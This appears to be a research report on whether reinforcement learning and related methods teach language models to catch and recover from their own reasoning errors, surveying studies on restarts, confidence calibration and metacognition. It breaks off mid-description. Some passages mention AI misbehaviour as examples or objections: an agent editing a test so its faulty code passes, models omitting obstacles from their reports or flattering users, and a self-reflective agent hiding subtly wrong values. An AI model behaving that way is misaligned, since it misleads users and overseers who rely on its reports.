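Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models and found that it usually comes from the training data. They examined 18 models that hardly ever wrote "wait" after pretraining and then went straight to reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 still almost never used the word. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens. OLMo-3, by contrast, picked up the word in a late stage of pretraining that included reasoning written by other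 models. Its rate rose from 0.04 to 4 per 1,000 tokens before any reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can make the habit more common or remove it. It raised OLMo-3's rate from about 5 to nearly 13 per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions full of "Wait", then applied their own version of reinforcement learning. The model stopped using the word, and its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

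Counting a word doesn't measure a model's ability to reconsider, because the model can reconsider in other words or silently. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested this ability more directly by giving wrong reasoning to models at various points in pretraining, and found that they could already correct some of it. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also concludes that self-reflection develops during pretraining.

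On balance, reinforcement learning seems to strengthen the habit of rechecking and backtracking far more often than it creates it, though some evidence suggests it can create it. *SRPO* (2025) reports that both behaviours were rare early in reinforcement learning and became more frequent. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) shows examples of both in a Llama model that had no supervised fine-tuning on them. These observations are also compatible with reinforcement learning having strengthened a habit that was already present but rare.

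Reinforcement learning may also make the habit of writing "wait" more useful. Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in sound reasoning and recorded whether OLMo-3 wrote "wait" within two sentences. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% after an error, and from 19.9% to 25.4% when there was none. The model got better at distinguishing errors from sound steps, but in ordinary use most of its "waits" would still be false alarms. If one step in 20 is wrong, about 13% of them would follow a real error, compared with 11% before training. Models also generally notice planted errors more easily than their own.

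### Whether a change of mind helps

Attempts in which a model visibly changes its approach are usually less accurate than others. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) collected more than a million attempts by Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models at many points during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o found a change of approach in about 6% of them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14% of attempts with a change and 33% of those without. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the difference to about 8 points, so more than half of it arose because the model changed its approach more often on hard problems.

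A model is more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly, so the remaining 8 points don't show that changing course does harm. The study also provides little evidence about reasoning models at their best. Changes of approach didn't become more frequent during training, but the training was light and raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy only from 31% to 35%.

In a better test from the same paper, the researchers followed each attempt with a sentence telling the model to reconsider and had it answer again, which raised its accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected about 23% of its wrong first answers and replaced about 23% of its right ones with wrong ones. At those rates, reconsidering helps only a model that is wrong more often than right. Stronger models do less damage when they recheck their answers unprompted, but they also gain little. *First Try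 Matters* found that eight reasoning models used between 17% and 48% of their tokens on reasoning after their first answer, which raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Training on rechecks can still help by improving the first answer. *First Try Matters* compared models fine-tuned on solutions cut off after the first answer with models fine-tuned on solutions that included rechecks up to the sixth answer. Training on the longer solutions raised accuracy by 4.05 points more, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The researchers suggest that rechecks show the model several ways to solve the same problem.

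### Restarting from the first bad step

A reward for the whole attempt doesn't show which step was wrong. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have the model find that step itself. The model writes its reasoning as a series of separate thoughts. When an attempt fails, the same model reads it and identifies the first wrong thought. A program deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model writes four continuations from what is left. All four start from the same point, so differences in their rewards can only come from what follows. The model is trained only on these continuations and on four ordinary attempts at the same problem.

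In theory, restarting at the right steps makes learning much more efficient. If a better choice would matter at only one step in ten, a method that always restarts at such steps needs about a hundredth as many samples as one that restarts at random. This assumes the method can identify those steps perfectly.

The researchers trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten sets of questions. With restarts at the step it had named, Qwen2.5-14B did better than with any other method on seven of the ten, and OLMo-3-7B on six. Four of Qwen's results show an odd pattern:

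| Qwen2.5-14B | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Random restarts | Restarts at the named step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| Common-sense questions | 65.8% | 66.1% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Materials science | 30.0% | 29.4% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| Physics | 26.6% | 26.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |

The model didn't improve on the kind of problem it had trained on, yet gained 19 points in physics. Training may have changed something more general, such as how it sets out its answers, though the physics scores also varied widely between training runs. Random restarts produced most of these gains, so finding the wrong step can't be the main reason for them. Finding it mattered more for OLMo-3-7B. That model did worse with random restarts than with no training on three of these four kinds of question where the results allow a comparison: common sense, materials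 science and physics. In programming, it learned two to three times as fast with restarts at the named step as with ordinary GRPO or random restarts. But it was tested on the same problems it had trained on, with only the checks on its programs changed.

Models locate their errors only moderately well. Samanta and colleagues compared where the trained OLMo-3-7B chose to restart on programming tasks with where Claude Opus 4.5 placed the first error. OLMo restarted at or before that step about half the time. This measure is generous, because a model that always went back to the beginning would score 100%. Removing the error helped, but the model still failed in most cases. At least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time when the restart removed the error, compared with 16.3% when the error was still there.

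This training mainly teaches a model to take a better step where it used to go wrong. The model practises recovery only when it names a step that comes after the mistake, which leaves the mistake in place. Otherwise, the program removes the mistake. The trained model doesn't backtrack when it answers a question.

### Practising on wrong starts

Other methods deliberately leave the mistake in the context. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) used problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model already solved at least 121 times out of 128. The model learns little from such problems, because GRPO gives every attempt in a group zero weight when they all succeed. For each problem, the researchers took one of the rare failures, cut it at the point from which the model still succeeded about half the time, and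 had the model continue from there.

Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems gave 40.7%, but ordinary training on new problems of medium difficulty gave 44.0%, so most of the gain may come from practising on harder problems. The model also became better at recovering. Its accuracy fell more slowly as the wrong openings it was given got longer, though it also gained less from correct openings, presumably because it had become more likely to abandon them.

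*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recover from wrong starts written by a weaker model, and adjusts their length during training to keep recovery possible but difficult. Across five tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 42.2% with this training and 39.6% with ordinary GRPO. Training with correct openings from the weaker model instead gave 36.6%, so the gain doesn't come merely from starting partway through a solution.

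Wrong starts that the model itself wrote before training gave only 40.7%. Those mistakes soon became out of date, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that models learn best from their own mistakes. Xu and colleagues measured the recovery gap during training, using the first fifth of a wrong solution as the wrong start. For the model's own old mistakes, the gap averaged 14.9 points over the first 1,200 steps but only 2.2 over the last 200 of those steps. For the weaker model's mistakes, it averaged 6.9 points over the same 1,200 steps and 3.9 over the last 200.

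These figures are some of the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can shrink the recovery gap. But they come from the training problems, so the model may partly have learned to handle those particular openings.

### Early errors and bad training data

Reinforcement learning can also correct faulty reasoning that a model learned from flawed examples. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on school word problems in 361 ways, varying the kind of error in the examples, its position, and the share of examples that contained one. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. As the share of flawed examples rose from zero to 100%, the model's solve rate fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 60% of the problems regardless of how many examples had been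 flawed.

The fine-tuning seems to have taught the model mainly how to format an answer. Without fine-tuning, reinforcement learning reached 35%. After fine-tuning on just eight examples of false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, it reached 69.3%, which was better than after fine-tuning on thousands of correct solutions. This result may be specific to a small model that needed help with the format.

The study doesn't test whether the model can repair an error while answering, but when Misra and colleagues read wrong answers from a partly trained model, they found that early errors typically carried through to the end. Although reinforcement learning had made up for the flawed examples, a mistake in a new answer could still make the rest of that answer wrong.

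### Agents learn more about recovery

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning teaches recovery comes from tasks in which the model acts, sees a result and acts again. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO on a programming task and on FrozenLake, a game in which the player must cross a grid safely. They put both versions in the same situations and scored their next actions.

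| | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model's next action was better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after a planted error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success after a planted error, before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success after a planted error, after training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model was clearly better at choosing the next step just after an error, but no better at choosing an ordinary next step. In mathematics, by contrast, ordinary reinforcement learning improved first attempts but not correction. A likely reason for the difference is that agents get feedback after a mistake, such as a failed test.

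The recovery gap in programming may still have grown. The trained model's success after an error rose by 15.6 points, but its score on whole tasks rose by about 33 points on a 100-point scale during training. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Recovery also depends on having enough turns. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. Rewarding only the final result doesn't discourage mistakes that can be fixed later, so the model may learn to submit a rough program, read the test results and improve it. This is sensible in programming but dangerous when an action can't be undone. Varying the number of turns during training reduced the problem.

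### What remains unrepaired

On some tasks, recent models still fail to correct most of their wrong answers. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, gave 11 models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. The models corrected between 3.1% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 22.8% (Qwen 3.8 Max) of their wrong first answers. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected 6.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.9%. We can learn little about the full reasoning of OpenAI's models from their figures, because their visible text averaged no more than about 150 characters.

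The models often failed to fix problems they had noticed or keep improvements they had found. In 33% to 67% of the attempts where a model recognised a conflict between its answer and the clues, it made no effective revision. Doubao 2.1 Pro improved on its answer or its evidence 1,084 times and dropped the improvement 653 times. Removing the earlier reasoning made models less likely to keep a wrong answer, but only slightly more likely to find the right one. The study doesn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it shows which failures remain but not what training changed.

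These failures fit the earlier finding that reasoning models often follow irrelevant thoughts placed in their reasoning, even though they can ignore wrong answers from earlier turns.

It's unclear whether gains in mathematics carry over to tasks without checkable answers. Samanta and colleagues' models improved in subjects they hadn't trained on, and Xu and colleagues' training raised scores on a general reasoning test in three of four comparisons, but all these tests have answer keys. *Self-ReSET* (2026) extends the approach to safety by restarting a model from its own unsafe reasoning and rewarding it for returning to a safe answer. This still requires a way to check whether the answer is safe.

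Open-ended work often has no such check. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures when models reflected on their answers to an open-ended task. Samanta and colleagues describe training without checkable rewards as an open problem. For an essay or a business plan, a person or another model would have to judge the work and assign the reward. If the judge overlooked a mistake, the model would get the same reward for leaving it as for fixing it.

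## Can models be trained to notice when they are confused?

Researchers have trained models to state their confidence more accurately and to predict which questions they will get right, but these studies didn't test whether the models then recovered from more of their mistakes. This work is part of a broader proposal called self-monitoring training, which includes any training meant to make a model notice its own errors or confusion and act on them. The proposal is most attractive for open-ended work, where there is no answer key. A person writing a business plan, for example, often senses that an argument has gone wrong and goes back to find out why.

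### The case for teaching it

People catch many of their mistakes through habit. They add up a bill again because the total looks too high, stop when they realise they no longer follow an argument, or try a second method when two results disagree. They also judge how much checking a question needs. Psychologists call this metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. These habits require little extra knowledge, and the skill is mostly in remembering to use them at the right moment.

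With practice, people check their own reasoning automatically, so they hardly notice doing it and seldom write it down. Text contains many examples of grammar and reasoning, but a finished text usually leaves out the moments when its author suspected a mistake and changed course. A model trained on such text could therefore learn to write good arguments without learning to notice and correct mistakes in its own reasoning. Reinforcement learning might not teach this either, if it mostly strengthens habits that a model already has.

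Developers could teach these habits more directly by fine-tuning a model on good critiques of its own work, or on recordings of skilled people thinking aloud as they work. They could train it to use the signs of error already present in its activations, or reward it for judging its own answers correctly. An outside program could also impose the checks.

If models learned to notice when they are confused, they would become more capable, since a lack of such habits may explain why they fail at tasks that people who know less can do. They might also become better aligned, meaning more likely to act as their developers and users intend, because some bad actions are mistakes even by the model's own standards. For example, a coding agent about to change a test so that its faulty program passes might notice, if it stopped to check, that this conflicts with its instructions and the rest of its training.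 The same habit could stop a model with a long-term memory from saving a passing idea as a high-priority goal.

The ability to notice confusion would also help if developers use models for alignment research, as they plan to. Plausible but wrong arguments are hard to spot in that field, so a model that noticed errors in its own arguments would be a safer assistant. These benefits assume that the model's values are already mostly good, because self-monitoring can only help a model apply the values it has.

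### People and models on the same problems

The most direct evidence that models lack these habits comes from a comparison with people in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025), which examined about 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models. For the comparison, the researchers recorded people thinking aloud on 30 problems, which gave 1,346 records, and had 15 open models solve each problem once. Ten were story problems with a definite answer, ten asked for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten were open-ended case analyses. In one of the case analyses, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person, and the solver has to explain why and suggest what to do. GPT-4.1 scored each record for 28 elements of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

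People paid more attention to their goals and their own limits on open-ended problems than on well-defined ones, whereas models paid less. Models also checked their work much less on open-ended problems, while people checked theirs about as much on both kinds. This fits the idea that models learned to check their work from training on problems whose answers a program can verify.

When models answered wrongly, they spent a 71% smaller share of their reasoning on checking steps than when they answered correctly, yet the text stayed almost as coherent. People's wrong answers were noticeably less coherent than their right ones and contained more remarks about the person's own limits, such as not being good at this type of problem. Readers can therefore spot failing reasoning more easily in people than in models.

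These results don't show that people are better at catching mistakes, as some of the average scores make clear:

| Element, adjusted for length | People, right answers | People, wrong answers | Models, right answers | Models, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Going back to earlier steps | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

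People also checked less in their wrong answers, though the difference was smaller. Across all answers, models scored 0.67 for verification and people scored 0.41. Judging from the paper's averages, models got about 80% of their attempts right and people about 40%. The grading may have favoured models, because GPT-4.1 graded answers to open-ended problems by comparing them with answers Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. Speech also leaves out steps that people take without thinking. Even so, the people in this study often expressed doubt and still got the answer wrong, much like agents that notice a problem and fail anyway.

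Li and colleagues also tested whether advice helps models. For each type of problem, they identified the order of steps associated with success, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into instructions, and put these before the question. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points for the five strongest models, barely changed for the middle five, and fell by 3.6 points for the weakest five. The strongest models improved most on dilemmas, which have no fully satisfactory answer, gaining 18.8 points.

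That last gain is hard to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the advice and the answers used for grading, so models may partly have learned to answer more like Claude. The advice for dilemmas also told models to set out the competing positions, think of ways to resolve them and follow the consequences of each. This is good practice, but it doesn't involve looking for mistakes.

### Do models act on their own confidence?

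*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats judging one's chance of success, noticing errors and correcting them as separate abilities. Training can similarly aim to teach a model to state its confidence accurately, predict success before trying, or change course when its confidence falls. Only changing course is a form of recovery, and the other two skills help a model recover only if it acts on its estimates.

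Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models act on their confidence without being trained to, using methods that psychologists developed for animals. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate has answered earlier questions. For each new question, it then chooses whether to answer or let the teammate answer, with the goal of getting the most correct answers for the team. A model that can tell which questions it will get wrong should hand those over.

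Models were only weakly able to choose which questions to answer themselves and which to leave to a teammate. Ackerman compared their choices with whether they had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Across models released between March 2024 and August 2025, the correlation never exceeded 0.3, though newer models tended to do better. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose well enough for the team to beat both of its members, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. A lack of self-knowledge may not be the only reason for these weak results, since OpenAI's models almost always answered too many questions themselves, including when the teammate was better.

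In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and must give a different one without seeing the first. To do this reliably, it must work out what it would have said. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Both games measure what models do, not just what they say, but neither measures recovery, since a changed answer can still be wrong.

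### Training a model to state its confidence

Models can learn to report their confidence far more accurately. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B each question several times and measured how often the answers agreed. They then fine-tuned each model to state a confidence score based on how often answers with that much agreement were right. On school mathematics, the average gap between GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 75 percentage points to 4.

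The researchers also trained the models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. The table shows the probability that GPT-4.1-mini gave a right answer a higher confidence score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. None of the three subjects was in the training data.

| Subject | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
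|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The skill carried over to new subjects, but practice at comparing questions didn't help models rate single answers. Training on both tasks worked best. If two tasks this similar need separate practice, a model that has learned to report low confidence may not have learned to go back and check its work.

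Some evidence suggests that training a model's choices can also improve its reports of confidence. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* trained Llama 3.1 8B only to choose between answering and deferring in a version of the Delegate Game. The model's stated confidence then matched its uncertainty better, although it had not been trained to state its confidence. This suggests that training helps a model use a signal it already has. Transfer from reports to choices would matter more for recovery.

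Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning instead. The model writes an answer with a confidence score for each sentence. Its score for the whole answer, F, is the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to how consistently the model makes the same claim when asked again. The model also predicts this score. When F earns an above-average reward, the method multiplies that part of the training signal by 1 + Z, where

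Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)².

If the actual score is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.8, Z is 1 and the signal doubles. If the model predicts 0.3, Z is 0.75 and the signal grows by a factor of 1.75. The poor prediction reduces the weight by only an eighth, so some of the benefit may come from giving good answers nearly double weight. However, the paper reports that experiments removing parts of the method support the role of the predictions. It also reports a gain of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, with accuracy on the questions about the same.

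By this standard, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time should express high confidence in it. Its reports would then accurately reflect its own state, which may well benefit users, but this won't help the model find the errors it makes consistently. Like Steyvers and colleagues, Liu and colleagues measured models' self-reports but not their recovery from mistakes.

### What a model learns when it predicts its own success

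In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked what this kind of training teaches. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the untrained models had to state a number in words, while the researchers read the trained models' predictions directly from their activations.

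On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed the model's true accuracy. On questions further from it, they followed the model's consistency, which is how strongly it favoured one option over the others, whether or not that option was right. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly. Its consistency is the same whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 90% if that option is right and about 3% if it is wrong.

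When a model has good knowledge of a subject, its more consistent answers are usually more accurate, so consistency is a useful guide. But consistency doesn't reveal errors that a model makes confidently. On medical questions, one trained model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, although it answered many of the questions wrong almost every time. This training would not prompt a model to reconsider those answers.

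Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn how well it does on a familiar topic by seeing its own results, much as an outside observer would. On an unfamiliar topic, it can rely only on its own beliefs, and it can't tell a firm false belief from a firm true one. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) also supports this view. It finds that models largely agree about which questions are hard, and that once this agreement is taken into account, their confidence gives no information about their own particular weaknesses.

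These models predicted their accuracy on facts they had to recall without reasoning. The training also left them unable to answer questions while making predictions, so the study measured only self-prediction. Long reasoning might give a model more evidence about its own errors.

### Changing course when confidence falls

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring recovery, though it involved no training. Nine models were asked for their confidence before and after answering. The scores predicted which answers were right, but the models didn't consistently reason longer when they were less confident. For one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an outside program then requested another attempt when the scores suggested that an answer was probably wrong, up to four attempts in all. A separate step chose among the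 answers.

Across 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. The gains came where the model had doubted its first answer:

| Confidence in the first answer | First attempt right | Right after retries |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 42% |
| Medium | 36% | 55% |
| High | 67% | 64% |

A new attempt could see the earlier answers and the reasons for doubting them, but not the earlier reasoning. The program had therefore removed most of the wrong start, so this isn't recovery in the strict sense. Extra attempts also help by themselves. Making four attempts at every question and combining them gave 53.7%, at nearly twice the cost. In a smaller test with 100 questions, retrying at random gave 45.7% and retrying by confidence gave 47.0%, far too small a difference to show that the confidence scores helped.

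Still, the experiment suggests how confidence training could help models recover. Only one of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had scores that passed all the researchers' reliability tests. Training might make other models' scores reliable enough to use, and further training might make a model retry without an outside program. The studies of confidence training did not try either step.

Prompts can produce some of this behaviour. *Think²* (2026) prompts models to plan, monitor and evaluate their work in stages, and reports three times as many successful self-corrections. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes fine-tuning in which a model learns from its own earlier predictions and gets better at detecting and explaining wrong ones. Training on repairs also has the model act on an error. Hu and colleagues trained an agent this way, and it recognised more of its errors but still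 rarely completed the task.

### Doubting the right answers

A model that reconsiders its answers will sometimes replace a right one with a wrong one, and GPT-4's reviews of its own answers showed that this lowers accuracy most when nearly all the answers are right. Accuracy can fall even if the model reconsiders wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose it reconsiders 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones, and that reconsidering fixes 40% of those wrong answers and spoils 10% of those right ones. A model that starts at 80% accuracy gains 4.8 points and loses 1.2, but one that starts at 95% gains 1.2 and loses about 1.4, so the same ability to notice mistakes leaves it slightly less accurate. The three-point loss on questions where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was confident fits this pattern, although the loss is small.

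Better confidence scores would let a model reconsider only when its confidence is low. This should prevent most false alarms, but the model couldn't catch errors it is sure about. To catch those, it needs evidence from outside its own beliefs, such as a failed test.

Training might also teach a model to sound doubtful without improving its judgement. McKenzie and colleagues' fine-tuned model started again more often but no more successfully, and when reasoning models recheck their first answer, they usually just confirm it. However, reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 better at telling planted errors from sound steps, and Tsui's model corrected more mistakes in mathematics after being fine-tuned mostly on other subjects.

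What developers reward makes a difference here. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* points out that when only right answers earn a reward, admitting uncertainty earns the same as being wrong. A model with any chance of being right then does best to answer confidently. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, answering pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

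p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with c = 3, when it is more than 75% sure. The rule rewards judgement because a model that expresses doubt needlessly loses points on questions it could have answered. Training still requires known correct answers.

### Narrow habits

The results on transfer suggest that a model may learn to monitor itself only in the situations it has practised. Confidence training on comparing questions didn't carry over to rating answers, and models predicted themselves accurately only on questions similar to those in training. In a long agent task, a model may need to notice that its belief about a file no longer matches the screen, which has little in common with answering a multiple-choice question.

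Varied practice can help. GPT-4.1-mini did best after training on both confidence tasks, though joint training didn't make Llama 3.1 70B any better at comparing questions. Hu and colleagues trained a model on repairs, and its results also improved on unfamiliar websites, so broader transfer is possible. But that model practised on whole tasks with real consequences, not on confidence scores. Practice on whole tasks seems more promising for teaching agents to recover.

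### Noticing a problem and telling the user

Better self-monitoring doesn't remove a model's incentive to please users. Models learn partly from people's ratings, and people may prefer an answer that agrees with them or reports success. A model could become better at spotting a flaw in a user's plan and still praise the plan. Commercial pressure may favour honesty as models take on more work, if businesses need correct work more than agreeable conversation. But training will probably continue to reward both, and correctness is easier to reward in programming than in open-ended advice.

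A newer model may not report problems any better than an older one. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that failures to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, became more frequent with these models in two of its tests, and that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce them. If instructions alone can do that, at least part of the problem is probably what the models report, not what they are able to notice. It is less clear why they leave obstacles out. They may be trying to make their work look successful, or they may have learned to write short summaries.

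### More capable models, and models that question their aims

Self-monitoring would make models more useful, which might speed up the development of systems that nobody can control. Supporters of self-monitoring reply that it would be worse to have increasingly capable systems that still don't catch their own mistakes, and that some unsafe behaviour comes from failing to work out the right action. They concede that the overall effect is uncertain. Studies so far don't help much to resolve this, because they measure accuracy and confidence, not how safely a more self-critical model behaves.

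The most serious objection to this training is that an agent taught to check whether its last action made sense might also evaluate whether its task does. An agent with good values may then refuse a harmful instruction or notice that it has drifted from what the user wanted. But the same reflection could make an agent with subtly wrong values pursue them more consistently and hide them better. Such an agent might also conclude that its developers gave it the wrong goals.

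One answer is that any system capable of long, difficult work will eventually reason about itself anyway, so developers would do better to study such reasoning while models are still weak enough to control. Another is to keep the training narrow. A model can be very good at mathematics without thinking much about itself, and checking a calculation doesn't require it to question why anyone wants the result. Researchers could test whether the habit stays that narrow by training a model only to check its steps, then measuring whether it questions its instructions more often than before on tasks that contain no mistakes.

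## Can restarting or an outside checker do the job instead?

A model that can't recover from a mistake may still succeed if something else removes the mistake. A program outside the model can stop a doubtful attempt and start again, resume from an earlier point, or run several attempts and keep the best. The program needs a way to tell bad attempts from good ones.

If a model continues after a suspected error, it keeps the mistake along with its work. Restarting discards both. Cutting back keeps the work before the cut, but removes the mistake only if the cut comes early enough. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) matches the response to the kind of failure, and sometimes the right response is to stop. An agent can retry after a reversible slip, but needs a new plan if it keeps repeating an action that has no effect. If it has lost work that it had already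 checked, it may need to return to an earlier state and plan again.

### When a restart pays

Suppose that 30% of a model's starts are bad, and that it succeeds 80% of the time after a good start and 10% after a bad one. Its overall success rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. If an alarm triggers one restart, the new attempt has the same odds of a bad start, so it also succeeds 59% of the time.

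| Bad starts caught | Good starts wrongly flagged | Attempts restarted | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| 50% | 10% | 22% | 65% |
| 90% | 10% | 34% | 71% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 59% |

Restarting after a bad start raises the chance of success by 49 percentage points, and restarting after a good one lowers it by 21. The alarm therefore helps as long as it flags fewer than 49/21, or about 2.3, good starts for each bad one. Good starts outnumber bad ones by exactly that ratio, so any alarm that does better than chance helps. Even with a perfect alarm, the success rate stays below 80%, because 30% of restarts also begin badly.

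The calculation assumes that every new attempt has the same 70% chance of starting well. If bad starts come from hard tasks, the task is just as hard after a restart. In the extreme case where 30% of tasks always produce a bad start and the rest never do, success stays at 59% however good the alarm is. Dropping attempts with weak openings, as Liao and colleagues did in mathematics, has the same limitation.

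Plain restarts gave coding agents almost no benefit in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict failure from the task description and the agent's last eight steps. When it predicted failure, a program stopped the run and the same agent started again. The researchers set the alarm threshold at a level where they accepted stopping about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of the tasks without restarts and 66.8% with them, so restarts added only slightly more successes than false alarms removed.

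Restarting raised success to 71.8% when the new run could use the old run's code. The model had no access to the earlier conversation, but it could inspect, apply or discard the old code changes, which came with a warning that they were unverified. If the alarm met its target exactly, it stopped about 17 runs per 100 tasks that would have succeeded. Restarts then solved about 17 tasks per 100 without the old code and 22 with it. Failed runs evidently often contain useful work that a plain restart discards.

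Wang and colleagues passed on code rather than a written summary because they had found that long summaries led the new run back to the old faulty reasoning. Correcting a run while it continued wasn't reliable either. When they reproduced an earlier method that inserts advice into the agent's context, it helped a weak agent but made a strong one worse.

### Where to cut

In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, the chance of rescuing a failed attempt dropped sharply after a certain point. Cutting the attempt just before that drop should keep the useful part and remove the harmful part. Trimming an agent's history, which helped on the running sum, is a cruder version of this, because it keeps the newest text even if that text contains mistakes.

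The researchers trained a small network of 130,000 parameters to choose where to cut a failed attempt. For each failed attempt, they tried cuts at up to eight paragraph breaks and had the model write eight continuations from each. They rewarded the network more for choosing breaks that led to more correct continuations, so nobody had to mark the error. A second small network estimates whether a finished attempt is wrong. If it probably is, a program keeps the text before the chosen break, adds the user message "Resolve this concisely." and has the model continue.

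The instruction worked far better as a user message than as part of the model's own text. In a failed attempt to find the side length of a hexagon, Qwen3-4B kept rechecking its work. It resumed rechecking when the instruction was placed in its own reasoning, but reached the right answer, 80, when the instruction came from the user at the same point. Adding "Wait" to the model's reasoning also made little difference, although it had helped greatly in Tsui's test. Tsui tested models that seldom check their work unprompted, whereas these reasoning models already do so often.

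Across four reasoning models and six mathematics tests, average accuracy was 55.3% with 16 attempts per question and one correction for each doubtful attempt, compared with 37.1% for 32 ordinary attempts. Learned cuts did better than random cuts, fresh attempts, and giving the instruction at the start. The last of these comparisons is the fairest test of whether keeping part of the attempt helps, because a fresh attempt also lacks the instruction.

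However, much of the gain probably comes from finishing within the token limit. Each attempt could use at most 8,192 tokens, and Qwen3-4B used about 7,700 on average on one test, so many attempts must have reached the limit before giving an answer. A request to be concise would help those attempts even if they contained no mistake. The largest gain, from 19.2% to 49.5%, came with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for which the inserted message also made the model skip the reasoning stage and go straight to the answer. When the limit was three times as high, the advantage disappeared for both Qwen3 models and shrank to seven percentage points for the DeepSeek model.

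The method was also about as accurate when it redid every attempt (55.2%) as when it redid only the wrong ones (55.9%). Redoing correct attempts seems to have done little harm here, presumably because the model usually found the answer again.

For an agent, returning to an earlier step also means restoring its files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the agent's context and working files at each step. A stuck agent can choose an earlier step, write a note about what it has learned and continue from there. The researchers compared this with continuing from the current state and with restarting from the beginning with notes, on 82 engineering assignments.

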